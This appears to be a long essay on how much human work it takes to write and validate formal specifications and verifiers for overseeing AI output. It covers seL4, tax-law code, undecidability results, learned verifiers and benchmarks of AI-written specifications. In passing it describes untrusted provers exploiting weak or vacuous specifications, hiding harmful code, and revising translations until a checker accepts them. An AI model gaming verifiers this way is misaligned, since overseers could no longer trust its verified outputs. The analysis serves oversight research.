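These can take very different amounts of effort, even for a small piece of tax law. Section 121 of the US tax code lets people who sell their main home keep up to $250,000 of the profit tax-free if they owned it and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. Many married couples can keep up to $500,000, and there are further exceptions. In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) translated about 15% of the section into a programming language they had designed for legislation. This took only four two-hour sessions, but the participants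 included tax lawyers who had spent years learning the field.

To see whether lawyers could validate such code, Merigoux and colleagues gave 18 French law students a short introduction and then showed them code in which a "less than or equal" sign had been deliberately replaced with "greater than or equal". After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but only two of them spotted the mistake. The researchers found this encouraging for beginners. The study was small and informal, but it suggests that a specification can be much quicker to write than to check, especially for readers who don't know the field.

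### Long searches for short answers

The best case for easy verifiers comes from problems whose answers are hard to find but quick to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of Sudoku. Another of his examples is fitting 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. Finding a good arrangement takes a long search, but a short program can measure the outer hexagon and check that the inner ones don't overlap. (This is enough to show that one arrangement beats another. Showing that no better one exists would take a proof.)

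Wei expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify, because developers can train a model on anything they can measure. He lists five conditions that make a task suitable, including fast checking and little noise, and the first is that everyone agrees on what a good solution is. For a new kind of task, reaching that agreement may be most of the work of writing a verifier, so Wei's argument mainly applies after people have agreed.

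He also gives examples where checking is no easier than doing the work. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing whether a diet of bison and broccoli is healthy would take years. People can sometimes make checking easier by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests. But somebody has to solve the problem to write the key, so this mostly saves work when many people submit solutions to the same problem.

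One of Wei's examples is too optimistic. He writes that any layperson can quickly check whether a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can see that the photos load, but can't tell whether strangers can read private messages.

Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme case of a short statement with a long proof. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics or Lean that people wrote was the statement of the theorem. Claude wrote the remaining 13 million lines in eleven days, including 29,511 theorems. AI agents also wrote and checked the statements of these theorems, and caught several false ones early. Nobody had to validate these intermediate statements to trust the result, because a false statement has no proof.

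### The proportions of seL4

Software specifications are longer than the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, but they can still be much shorter than the proofs that software meets them. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) recorded how much work went into each part of their operating-system kernel.

| Part | Lines | Work by one person |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | about 4 months |
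| Prototype in the language Haskell | 5,700 | about 2 years |
| Final program in C | 8,700 | about 2 months |
| Proof | about 165,000, or 200,000 with libraries and generated parts | about 20 years, including 9 on reusable tools and methods |

The abstract specification describes what each operation does, but not how. Writing it took about a sixtieth of the time spent on the proof. It also took less than a sixth of the 2.2 years spent building the kernel, which is evidence against the common complaint that a specification is always as much work as the program. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls writing a specification "vastly easier and quicker" than writing a proof by hand. For this reason, he expects AI to bring verification into ordinary software engineering.

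The advantage seems to increase with size. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, cites studies in which effort grew in proportion to proof length, and proof length grew with the square of the statement's length. A specification ten times as long would then need a proof about a hundred times as long. The developers of the operating system LionsOS therefore split it into small modules with simple specifications, as they explain in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025). If ten modules each have a tenth of the specification, each needs about a hundredth as much proof, so together they need about a tenth as much.

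More recent proofs are even longer relative to the code. *SafeJIT* (2026) presents a verified engine that translates programs into machine code while they run. The engine has 6,500 lines of C and about 485,000 lines of Lean, or 75 lines of Lean for each line of C. An earlier version had 4,400 lines of C and 194,000 lines of Lean, so the Lean code grew much faster than the C code.

But the four months spent on seL4's specification leave out some of the work it needed. The first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to a more detailed one. About half of these changes fixed mistakes in the design, and the others made the proof easier. Klein and colleagues also don't report how much work it takes to check whether the specification describes what users expect.

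Specifications also look smaller next to the proof than next to the program. Written in the same notation, seL4's specification is a third as long as its C code. In the verified compiler CompCert, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, the compiler takes about 6,000 lines, the definitions of the languages it handles take 4,000, and the proof takes 32,000. Most software developers have never written a proof, so if AI writes both the program and the proof, it saves them the work of programming. Writing the specification may add back a large part of that work.

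### When the specification is nearly the program

A tax calculation involves almost no search. Many US taxpayers, for example, can deduct state and local taxes up to a limit. For 2025, the limit is $40,000, minus 30% of any income above $500,000, but never less than $10,000 (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026, *Law And Order*). For someone who earns $550,000, it is $40,000 − 0.3 · $50,000 = $25,000. A computer can calculate the limit directly from a precise statement of this rule, so anyone who has written the specification has also written the program.

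Han and colleagues had AI translate US tax forms and their instructions into more than 10,000 lines of Lean. OpenTaxSolver, a human-written program for preparing tax returns, has about 16,000 lines of C. The best version of the AI's code gave correct results for all 51 returns that accountants had prepared as a test. The code was easy to write, but to find and fix its mistakes, the researchers used worked returns from OpenTaxSolver, which gave the expected value for every line of a form. They note that matching these examples doesn't guarantee correct results for every taxpayer.

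French family benefits show a similar pattern. Merigoux and colleagues needed about 1,500 lines for the rules, including the text of the law, while an existing Python program for the same calculation has 365. The longer version was still worth writing because, by comparing the two, they found that the Python program wrongly applied an income limit to families with one child in overseas territories.

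Some of this work also has to be repeated. The French tax code has about 3,500 pages, and *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020) reports that the government updates the rules in its tax program every year as the law changes.

Ordinary applications can be harder to specify, because nobody has written their rules down. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that a complete formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself, a problem it calls "specification inversion". The essay offers no measurements to support this. The verified kernels and compilers don't refute it, though, because researchers have tended to choose systems whose behavior they could describe cleanly.

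Even those systems have gaps in their documentation. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (Baumann, Beckert and colleagues, 2012) describes work on PikeOS, a kernel used in aircraft. According to the PikeOS manual, one operation changes the priority of a running task and returns the old priority. Suppose a task uses it to change its priority from 10 to 20. If another task interrupts and sets the first task's priority to 15 before the operation has recorded the old value, the operation returns 15, although the first task probably expects 10. The manual doesn't mention this case. Baumann and colleagues concluded that specification had replaced verification as the bottleneck for large systems.

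Newer evidence of this comes from AI agents that fix problems in real software. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an agent fixed 85.0% of the problems unaided. When the researchers gave it a correct specification, it fixed between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the formal language. Less than half of the gain came from the specification revealing which parts of the program to change. Asking the agent to write its own specification did not help.

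### An executable specification is a slow program

Programmers often joke that a sufficiently detailed specification is just code. In one sense this is true of any specification that a computer can check, because a program can try every possible output and return the first one that passes. This works whenever a correct output exists, though it may take impractically long.

To sort 20 different numbers this way, a program might have to try all 20! ≈ 2.4 · 10¹⁸ arrangements, which would take up to 77 years at a billion per second. A good sorting program finishes in far less than a second. People who write only the specification avoid having to find an efficient method, which is most of the work for sorting. For the tax limit, they avoid very little work, because following the specification is already an efficient method.

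seL4's figures illustrate this too. The Haskell prototype was a working version of the kernel that ran in a simulator, and designing and testing it took about two years. Rewriting it as fast C code took only two months, because most of the decisions were already in the prototype.

In other cases, a slow program is a very useful specification. An Imperial College researcher is working on a verified system for running language models (*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*). A language model's next-word prediction is a well-defined mathematical function of the model's internal numbers and the preceding text, so a program that calculates it directly is a clean specification. The software that companies use is much harder to write because it needs many tricks to serve a large number of users quickly.

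Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) applies the old joke to AI. OpenAI had released a document from which AI agents were supposed to build Symphony, a program for managing other agents. The document is already a sixth as long as OpenAI's own version of the program, and it contains formulas, lists of data fields and passages that are close to code. Yet when the blogger asked Claude to build Symphony from it, Claude produced a faulty program.

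*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* objects that a specification allows a whole set of programs, whereas code is one of them. Someone who asks for a tool that converts miles to kilometers may not care whether it multiplies by 1.6 or 1.609. The specification is detailed enough if they would be happy with any program it allows. This answers the joke well, but the article assumes in a footnote that the programmer acts in good faith and doesn't, for instance, add code that secretly mines cryptocurrency. An untrusted prover may not, so people have to rule out harmful outputs that they would never need to mention to a colleague. This makes specifications for oversight longer than ordinary ones.

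### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, thinks puzzles like Sudoku make people too confident that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Such puzzles belong to *NP*, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in this class are much harder to solve than to check. Wentworth points out that we can infer little from this about problems outside NP. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops, which is easy even though no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will stop.

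Critics reply that people can ask for a program that obviously stops, or for one with a proof that it does, and reject anything else. Self-proving models rely on the same idea. Rejecting a correct answer does little harm as long as the model can find another that it can prove correct.

The objection is stronger when somebody is trying to deceive the checker. A careful programmer can write secure software by sticking to simple methods. Someone who receives a large program from an untrusted source has to rule out weaknesses anywhere in it, which may be harder than writing a secure program. Other AI systems can search for weaknesses, and people can usually confirm one that has been pointed out, but a failed search doesn't show that the program is secure. A formal proof can show that the program is secure because it covers every possible input, but only under the definition of "secure" that people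 wrote down.

The dispute also concerns properties that nobody has written down. People can't ask whether choosing a refrigerator is a problem in NP until somebody defines a good refrigerator. A buyer may notice some faults without being able to build a better refrigerator, and miss others for years. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, considers most solutions easy to verify. If that were right, Wentworth writes, people could delegate work in a deep and general sense. Proofs support that view for properties that people can state, but they don't help with faults that nobody thought to exclude.

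### When people learn the question from the work

Some specifications are hard to write because people discover what they want only while doing the work. Mathematicians arrived at better definitions of a polyhedron by studying where proofs failed, and the engineers who worked on seL4 and PikeOS kept revising their specifications as they tried to prove them. Baumann and colleagues describe a cycle of formalizing requirements, adding intermediate conditions and proving each part, repeated until nothing needs to change. The final specification is then a product of the work, so the effort of writing it can't be separated from the effort of doing the work.

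AI can speed up this cycle, but people learn less from it if the AI repairs the specification on its own and reports only the final version.

Work that depends on concepts people don't have is even harder to specify. In 1800 a hospital could have asked for a way of doing surgery that led to fewer deaths from fever, and tested any proposal by counting deaths. But it couldn't have required surgeons to kill the microbes on their instruments, because doctors didn't yet know that microbes cause disease. People in this position can often specify the outcome they want in familiar words. But to prove beforehand that a method will achieve it, they need a model of how the world works, and that model may depend on the missing concepts. Without such a proof, they have to try the method, which is dangerous if a failure would do great harm.

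### A simple cost model

Some simple arithmetic helps combine these cases. Suppose that n tasks share the same definitions. Then

human hours per accepted task = D/n + s + v,

where D is the cost of the shared definitions, s the cost of writing one task's statement, and v the cost of validating it. Understanding the field has no term of its own. It is part of D when experts develop the definitions, and part of v when a reader has to learn the field before judging a statement.

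The numbers below are only illustrative, but D has some basis. Communications of the ACM's *It's the Specification, Stupid!* estimates that 8 to 10 reusable specifications for the world's basic software, such as operating systems and databases, would take 100 to 120 person-years. That is 10 to 15 person-years each, or very roughly 20,000 hours. Suppose also that a statement takes 2 hours to write and 8 hours to validate.

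| Situation | D/n | s | v | Human hours per accepted task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 20,000 | 2 | 8 | 20,010 |
| 1,000 tasks | 20 | 2 | 8 | 30 |
| 1,000 tasks, with a prover 100 times faster | 20 | 2 | 8 | 30 |
| 1,000 tasks, with AI writing the statements | 20 | 0 | 8 | 28 |

If an expert could do each task without AI in 40 hours, writing the definitions would save time overall from the 667th task on. Each task would still take at least 10 hours for its own statement and validation, however many tasks there were.

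A faster prover does not directly lower the average, because the formula contains no proving time. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work, according to Hales, whereas Claude needed eleven days for Fermat's Last Theorem. That speed saves work for anyone who would have written the proof by hand, but reading either theorem's statement takes as long as before. Faster provers can lower the average indirectly by making it worthwhile to attempt more tasks with the same definitions.

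If the prover succeeds more often and fails on only half of the statements, people have to write two statements for each accepted task. With 1,000 accepted tasks, the figure rises from 30 hours to 40 if they validate every statement in advance, but only to 32 if they wait to validate each statement until the prover has proved it. Waiting is reasonable when an unproved statement does no harm.

AI seems likely to lower s more than v. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites two early studies in which AI shifted people's effort from writing requirements to reviewing them. In the illustration, people would save only 2 of the 30 hours if they spent no time writing statements. If reviewers find an AI's statements harder to understand than their own, v could rise enough to outweigh that saving.

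Large libraries reduce each task's share of D. By Hales's count, Mathlib contains over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors. Anyone stating a new theorem in a well-covered field can reuse these definitions. But n includes only the tasks completed before the definitions change, so if a tax law changes every year, D is spread over only one year's tasks.

### Which tasks get cheaper

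The model suggests a rough ordering of tasks by how much of the work is writing the verifier, from a small part to possibly most of it.

| Kind of task | Main human cost | Compared with doing the work |
|---|---|---|
| A faster version of a trusted program | Almost none, since the old program is the specification | Much easier |
| A theorem in an established field | Reading a short statement | Much easier |
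| A search with a measurable goal, such as packing hexagons | Writing the measure | Much easier |
| A kernel or compiler that many products use | Shared definitions | Much easier than the proof, somewhat easier than the program |
| A program for complicated rules, such as tax law | Writing and validating every rule | About as hard |
| A one-off application with unwritten requirements | Finding out what users want | As hard or harder |
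| Research that changes its own question | Revising the definitions | Part of the work itself |
| Work in concepts that people lack | Understanding the field | Perhaps impossible in advance |

An activity can appear in more than one row. Writing a tax program is about as hard as specifying it, but once the program exists, millions of people can use it. The effort spent on the rules is then tiny per return, and the remaining work is mostly entering and checking the taxpayer's own figures.

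When no human can do the work, we can't compare the effort of writing the verifier with the hours a human would need. Oversight then depends on whether people can write and validate a specification at all. They can for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians stated the problem in the nineteenth century and Mathlib already contains the definitions. A plan for reorganizing a country's power grid might be no harder for an AI to find than that proof, but engineers would first have to agree on which failures, costs and risks the plan must avoid.

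## Do theorems limit how far verifier writing can be automated?

If AI could write specifications and reliably tell whether they are faithful, most of the human hours in the cost model would disappear. Some theorems seem to rule this out. Bastounis and colleagues, who compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code, also proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a mathematical text is well defined enough to translate faithfully. Even an algorithm that could solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, could not always do this. They conclude, informally, that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem.

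### A number that may not exist

Their example is a textbook that lists polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. Each equation contains a number n and unknowns x₁, x₂ and so on. The author picks one equation and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which it has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that, obviously, (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

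If the equation is x₁ + x₂ + n = 3, it has solutions when n is 0, 1, 2 or 3, but not when n is 4. So N is 4, r is 1/5, and both sides of the author's identity equal 36/25. But if the equation is x₁ + x₂ = n, it has a solution for every n, namely x₁ = n and x₂ = 0. In that case N and r don't exist, so the remark doesn't refer to any number.

Bastounis and colleagues show that Lean can accept a translation of the remark even in this second case. The translation defines N with `sInf`, a Mathlib function that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty, much as Lean's 2 / 0 equals 0. The set here is empty, so N becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean confirms the identity. An AI that revises its translation until Lean accepts it could easily stop here, and nobody would learn that the textbook's definition leaves N undefined.

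### Why no algorithm can decide every case

The proof connects these equations to computer programs:

1. The theorem that settled Hilbert's tenth problem makes it possible to turn any program into an equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. Nine unknowns are enough.
2. For such an equation, N exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.
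3. An algorithm that could always tell whether N exists could therefore tell whether any given program stops on every input.
4. No algorithm can do that, even with a black box that answers every halting question.

With the black box, one could test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, ending the search at the first input on which the program runs forever. If the program stops on every input, the search never ends, and no other method avoids this for every program.

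Bastounis and colleagues then add further "for every" and "there is" conditions to the definition of N. Each added layer makes the problem harder, without limit. A translator that always either gives a faithful translation or reports that none is possible would have to solve the problem at every level.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every text. It doesn't show that any particular text is hard, or how often hard texts occur. Authors who write "the smallest n such that" have usually shown that such an n exists. The misstatements in DeepMind's collection mostly had ordinary causes, such as a missing condition, and reviewers fixed them without solving any undecidable problem.

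The theorem also applies to human translators if an algorithm could in principle reproduce their reasoning. It therefore gives no reason to prefer people to AI for this work.

It also doesn't strengthen the argument that a proof checker can't certify a definition. Whether N exists is a mathematical question, so the answer doesn't depend on what anyone meant. Someone who knew every mathematical truth could answer it and still not know whether the users of a divisor program want −12.

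Most importantly, the theorem assumes a translator that must always give a definite answer. A translator could instead answer "I don't know" or ask the author to prove that N exists. Bastounis and colleagues agree that a trustworthy translator would often have to answer "I don't know", even for some texts that have a faithful translation.

A translator could also leave the gap visible. Mathlib has another function for finding the smallest number with a given property, `Nat.find`, which requires a proof that such a number exists. If the text gives no proof, the translator can write `sorry` in its place without deciding whether N exists. The gap will then appear in Lean's list of axioms.

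Researchers disagree about whether this would count as faithful. Bastounis and colleagues require a translator to refrain from translating when the text is not well defined. In *FaithformBench* (2026), a translation of a flawed text should reproduce the flaw, and giving no output counts as a failure. Either policy is acceptable for oversight, since both prevent a gap in the original from turning into a theorem that looks complete.

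So developers can get around the theorem by building translators that recognize when they lack the information to decide. Current models are bad at this. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, gave eight models pairs of informal and formal statements but withheld the surrounding text. For example, one textbook statement concerns a vector space V, and only an earlier passage explains that its scalars may be real or complex. A Lean version that covers only complex scalars is unfaithful, but nobody can tell from the statement alone. For 85 of the 146 pairs, the right response was that the available material didn't settle whether the formal statement was faithful. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, recognized only 24 of these (28.2%). A person could have settled them by finding the missing page, so the models failed at something much easier than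 the problems in the theorem.

### No general test for sound verifiers

A similar theorem applies to the verifier itself. In the early 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Soundness is such a property, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is a sound verifier. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) lists Rice's theorem among the obstacles to verification and describes a hypothetical "meta-verifier" that could check whether other verifiers are correct.

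The divisor verifier shows why no meta-verifier can handle every case, even if all the verifiers it examines are fast and always finish. For any program P, we can change the divisor verifier so that it first runs P for as many steps as there are digits in the two input numbers. If P stops by then, the verifier accepts whatever answer it received. Otherwise, it makes the usual checks.

If P never stops, the altered verifier behaves exactly like the original and is sound. But if P stops after, say, a billion steps, the verifier accepts any answer for numbers with a billion digits or more. Anyone who could always tell whether such a verifier is sound could also solve the halting problem.

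In practice, people can accept only verifiers that come with a proof of soundness, much as Wentworth's critics suggested accepting only programs that come with a proof that they stop. A proof assistant's kernel then serves as the meta-verifier. The soundness proof still requires a formal definition of which answers are wrong, but people already faced the difficulty of writing one, so Rice's theorem adds little to it.

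### Learning a verifier from examples

When nobody can write that definition, an AI might still learn to recognize correct answers from examples, but the evidence would then be statistical. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) takes this approach to translation. It tests formal statements with probes instead of deciding their faithfulness outright, and proves a theorem about which errors the probes can detect. The authors report that using the test scores to guide a translator reduced its unfaithful outputs by 47%.

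*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) develops a more general theory for step-by-step solutions in ordinary language. The verifier reads a problem and a proposed solution and either accepts every step or points to the first faulty one. The learner starts with a family H of |H| candidate verifiers. The main results assume that one candidate is perfect, and the learner must use examples to find it or a verifier nearly as good.

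They show that the number of examples depends heavily on what people demand of the verifier. With a million candidates, the numbers of examples in the table are enough to give 99% confidence that training succeeds.

| What the verifier must achieve | Training data | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 99% of typical solutions correctly | Typical solutions, with the first mistake marked | 1,842 |
| For 99% of problems, accept every correct solution and no others | Problems with all their correct solutions | 1,842 |
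| Never accept a wrong solution, and for 99% of problems accept at least half of the correct ones | Problems with one random correct solution each | About 139 million |

The first number comes from a short argument. Suppose a candidate misjudges more than a share ε of typical solutions. It will get m random examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. To keep the chance that any bad candidate survives below δ, it is enough to have

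m = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With ε and δ both at 1%, this is (13.8 + 4.6)/0.01, or 1,842 examples. Raising the number of candidates to a billion would add only about 700 more, because the formula uses the logarithm of |H|.

But this guarantee covers only solutions like those in the training data. An AI that revises its solution after each rejection may soon produce solutions unlike any in that data, and a verifier used for oversight has to reject the wrong ones even if nobody anticipated them.

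The second row offers that protection for most problems with the same number of examples, because each example contains much more information. If people supply every correct solution to a problem, any step that departs from all of them is wrong. The learner can generate these wrong steps itself and discard every candidate verifier that accepts one. For this to work, the set of possible steps must be finite, and each problem must have few enough correct solutions for people to list.

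### Why soundness can cost so much more

Often people can't list every correct solution, and the learner sees only one for each problem. For this case, Balcan and colleagues use a rule that accepts a solution only if every candidate verifier consistent with the examples accepts it. Since the perfect verifier is always among these candidates, the rule never accepts a wrong solution. But it may reject many correct ones until the examples have eliminated most of the other candidates. The number of examples that suffices now grows in proportion to the number of candidates, |H|, instead of its logarithm.

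They also prove that some families allow no shortcut. For example, all the possible solutions to a single problem could be divided into a million equal groups, with every solution in one unknown group wrong and all the others correct. Each candidate rejects a different group, so a correct example eliminates only the candidate that rejects its group.

After 250,000 examples, at least 750,000 groups remain unseen. A verifier that accepts at least half of the correct solutions must accept solutions from at least 250,000 of these unseen groups. The chance that those 250,000 include the wrong group is at least a third.

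In this example, a program can judge 999,999 solutions in a million correctly just by accepting everything. But such a program is useless against a prover that searches for a wrong solution, because the prover needs to find only one.

Other families are much easier to learn. Suppose there are 20 possible axioms, and a solution is correct if it uses only permitted ones. There are 2²⁰ candidates, again about a million, one for each set of axioms that might be permitted. The learner can start by permitting none and add each axiom that appears in a correct solution. It never accepts a wrong solution, and the number of examples it needs grows roughly with the number of axioms rather than the number of candidates. People who understand a task well enough to break correctness into separate rules can therefore use much less training data.

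### Allowing a few mistakes during training

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to solutions that arrive in any order and may depend on the verifier's earlier decisions. After each decision, an expert points out the first mistake in the solution, if there is one. The learner can follow the majority of the remaining candidate verifiers. Each wrong decision rules out at least half of them, so a learner that starts with a million candidates makes at most 19 wrong decisions.

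If a verifier in training is never allowed to accept a wrong solution, then for some families it may have to reject correct ones 999,999 times. Allowing one wrong acceptance lowers the maximum number of mistakes to 1,413, and allowing two lowers it to 181. An expert can catch these wrong acceptances during training before they do harm, so insisting on perfect soundness from the start may be a poor use of the expert's time.

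The resulting verifier can make a weak AI much more reliable. An AI that gets each step right half the time completes a 20-step solution about once in a million attempts. With a good verifier, it can retry each step until an attempt passes, and say "I don't know" if none does. However, the guarantee covers a fixed AI that responds to the verifier's decisions, not one that developers keep training against the finished verifier. It also applies only to problems like those in training, whereas the soundness of a self-proving model's verifier covers every input.

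### Where people come back in

In both papers, somebody has to recognize correct work, though people don't have to write a definition of correctness. For simple accuracy, an expert must mark the first mistake in each faulty solution. For the stronger guarantees, the training data must include solutions known to be correct, and sometimes every correct solution. If the people supplying these solutions omit a valid one, the verifier may learn to reject it. An AI better than its supervisors is especially likely to find solutions they omitted.

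An archive of past expert reviews may not be enough to train a verifier. If a half-trained verifier wrongly rejects a correct step, the AI may try something that never came up in the experts' sessions. Balcan and colleagues prove that a verifier trained only on such records can make many more wrong acceptances than one trained by experts who judge what the AI and the verifier produce together. People can prepare the judgments in advance if each problem has only a few correct solutions and they supply all of them.

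Someone also has to choose the family of candidates. If no candidate is perfect, the 2025 results guarantee only a verifier almost as good as the best one, and the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. The cautious rule also loses its guarantee, because every candidate might accept the same wrong solution.

All these bounds assume the experts' judgments are correct. To train a verifier for power-grid plans this way, engineers would have to find the first mistake in perhaps thousands of plans. If they consistently overlooked one kind of failure, the verifier would learn to overlook it too, and more examples from the same engineers wouldn't correct this.

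## How well can AI write specifications?

Those theorems don't rule out that an AI could write most specifications correctly, and researchers have been measuring how often models succeed. Their tests mostly use small programming problems. The model reads a description in ordinary language and writes a formal specification with two parts. The *precondition* defines which inputs the program must handle, and the *postcondition* defines which outputs are correct for each input.

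*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A program receives a sorted list and a number k, and must return the first position of k, or −1 if k is absent. Positions start at 0, so for the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and k = 20, the correct output is 1. A careless postcondition might require only that the returned position contain k. It compiles, and every correct program satisfies it, but an incorrect program that returns 3 for this list can satisfy it too.

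Models often write conditions that are too weak to catch bugs. A typical example is a check that a list's length is at least zero, which is always true. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026) had an older model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, insert checks into correct programs. About 90% of the checks could run, and 63% held when the program ran correctly, but the model scored only 26% on rejecting versions of the programs with deliberate bugs.

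### Turning test cases into small theorems

To find weak specifications, researchers need test cases with wrong outputs as well as right ones. They also need a way to check each test case against the specification, which they can't always do directly because a specification is a logical condition, not a program.

*Symbolic specification testing* turns each test case into a small theorem. In the search example, one theorem states that the postcondition accepts the output 1, and another states that it rejects the output 3. Both are true if the specification is faithful, but the careless postcondition makes the second one false, so no prover can prove it.

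However, a prover can also fail because a true theorem is hard to prove. Suppose a program must tell whether a list contains two or more neighboring numbers whose sum is a multiple of k. The natural postcondition is that the answer is "yes" exactly when such a sum equals n·k for some integer n. To prove that "no" is correct for a given list, the prover has to rule out infinitely many values of n. If it fails, researchers have to leave the test case unresolved or ask another AI to judge it.

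In *AuxSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the AI writes the postcondition in its natural form and in a form a computer can run, which in this example checks whether k divides the sum. A single theorem can then establish that the two versions agree on every valid input, so researchers can run as many test cases as they like without proving each one separately.

### The latest scores

AuxSpec, from November 2026, covers 3,037 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website, and uses 300 of them as a test set. The model receives each problem's description, the limits on its inputs and a set of test cases, and must write a specification that compiles and gives the right verdict on every test case. AI judges must also approve the specification, partly because a model that sees the test cases could write one that fits only those.

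VERINA, a benchmark from 2025, has 189 problems with reference specifications written by experts. The model is normally given only the description, and the scoring program uses test cases to compare the model's specification with the hidden reference. Wang and colleagues tested models on both benchmarks, including a small open model they trained to write specifications. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded.

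| Model | AuxSpec test set | VERINA, description only | VERINA, with test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuxSpec's trained 27B model | 65.7% | 84.5% | 91.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.7% | 77.8% | 86.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 43.8% | 69.2% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.8% | 42.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, before training | 4.5% | 7.2% | 28.8% |

Training helped a lot, even on VERINA's problems, which the training data didn't include. None of the tests in this section covers GPT-6 or other models of its generation, so current models may do better.

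Many of the failures behind these scores would be harmless in oversight, because a specification that doesn't compile can't mislead anyone. When Wang and colleagues built their data set, most of the AI's recorded repairs fixed errors in the use of Lean, and only 3.1% responded to failed test cases.

Wrong specifications that are accepted matter more. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 specifications that had passed all the automatic checks and found 90 correct. In the other 10, the postcondition was right but the precondition allowed too many inputs, for instance because it omitted a guarantee that the answer fits in 32 bits. Such a mistake may make a correct program impossible to verify, but it doesn't let a wrong one through. That is encouraging, though the sample is small.

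Formalizing a problem for the data set cost an average of 65 cents in AI usage, including the repairs and a program that solves the problem, so writing a statement may soon cost almost nothing for problems like these.

### When the hidden reference is wrong

CLEVER, another benchmark from 2025, has 161 problems and is stricter. It accepts a specification only if somebody can prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification for every input, not just the test cases. A correct specification can still fail if nobody finds the proof or if the reference is wrong.

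Nair, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the problems from CLEVER and VERINA in four setups (*Beyond Type-checking*, October 2026). On CLEVER, 69% to 90% of its attempts compiled, depending on the setup, but an automatic search didn't prove any of them equivalent to the reference. The lack of proofs is only weak evidence against the specifications, because the search often fails on equivalent statements.

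Two of the reference specifications that Nair and colleagues print are faulty. One is for the area of a triangle with base a and height h. Because of a misplaced condition, it restricts the result only when a is 0, so it would accept an area of 999 for a base of 2 and a height of 3. GPT-5.6 correctly required the area to be ah/2.

The other is for a program that adds x and y. As printed, it requires that some number r exist such that, *if* the program returns r, then r − x − y = 0. Every program satisfies this, because r can be x + y whatever the program returns. GPT-5.6's version requires the program to return x + y. Nair and colleagues treat the two as equivalent and don't mention that the reference is vacuous, so even researchers who study faulty specifications can miss one that is only a line long.

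Researchers also constructed a specification to expose a gap in the usual tests. For the task of returning any integer greater than x, they combined the correct postcondition with a precondition that no input meets. The specification got a perfect score on the tests of right and wrong outputs, yet any program satisfies it because there is no input the program must handle. To catch this, researchers must also test that the precondition admits ordinary inputs.

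Scores can depend as much on the testing software as on the model. In the four setups, GPT-5.6 passed VERINA's tests on 0, 29, 61 and 95 of the 189 problems. Of the 469 recorded failures, 357 came with error messages from the testing software. When Wang and colleagues tested the same model on the same benchmark and supplied test cases, it reached 85.1%.

### Inputs made to break programs

Verus-SpecGym, from May 2026, doesn't need reference specifications. Its 581 problems come from the programming contest site Codeforces, and the models wrote specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Each model worked as an agent and could run the verifier and revise its draft, with a limit of 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem. It was given three sample test cases, and the rest were hidden until it submitted its specification.

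Many of the hidden cases come from contestants trying to break each other's programs. After a program passes the official tests, another contestant may submit a "hack", an input they expect it to fail on. If Codeforces rejects the input as invalid, a faithful precondition should reject it too. If the input is valid, Codeforces judges the program's output, which gives Agarwal and colleagues a realistic example of a correct or incorrect output.

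Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications didn't compile. If the tests had left out invalid inputs and wrong outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6%, so for almost a fifth of the problems, the only fault in its specification was that it was too permissive.

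In one of these problems, a program has to divide a range of whole numbers into pairs whose members share no factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that at least one number in each pair be odd. It therefore accepts 3 and 6, although both are divisible by 3.

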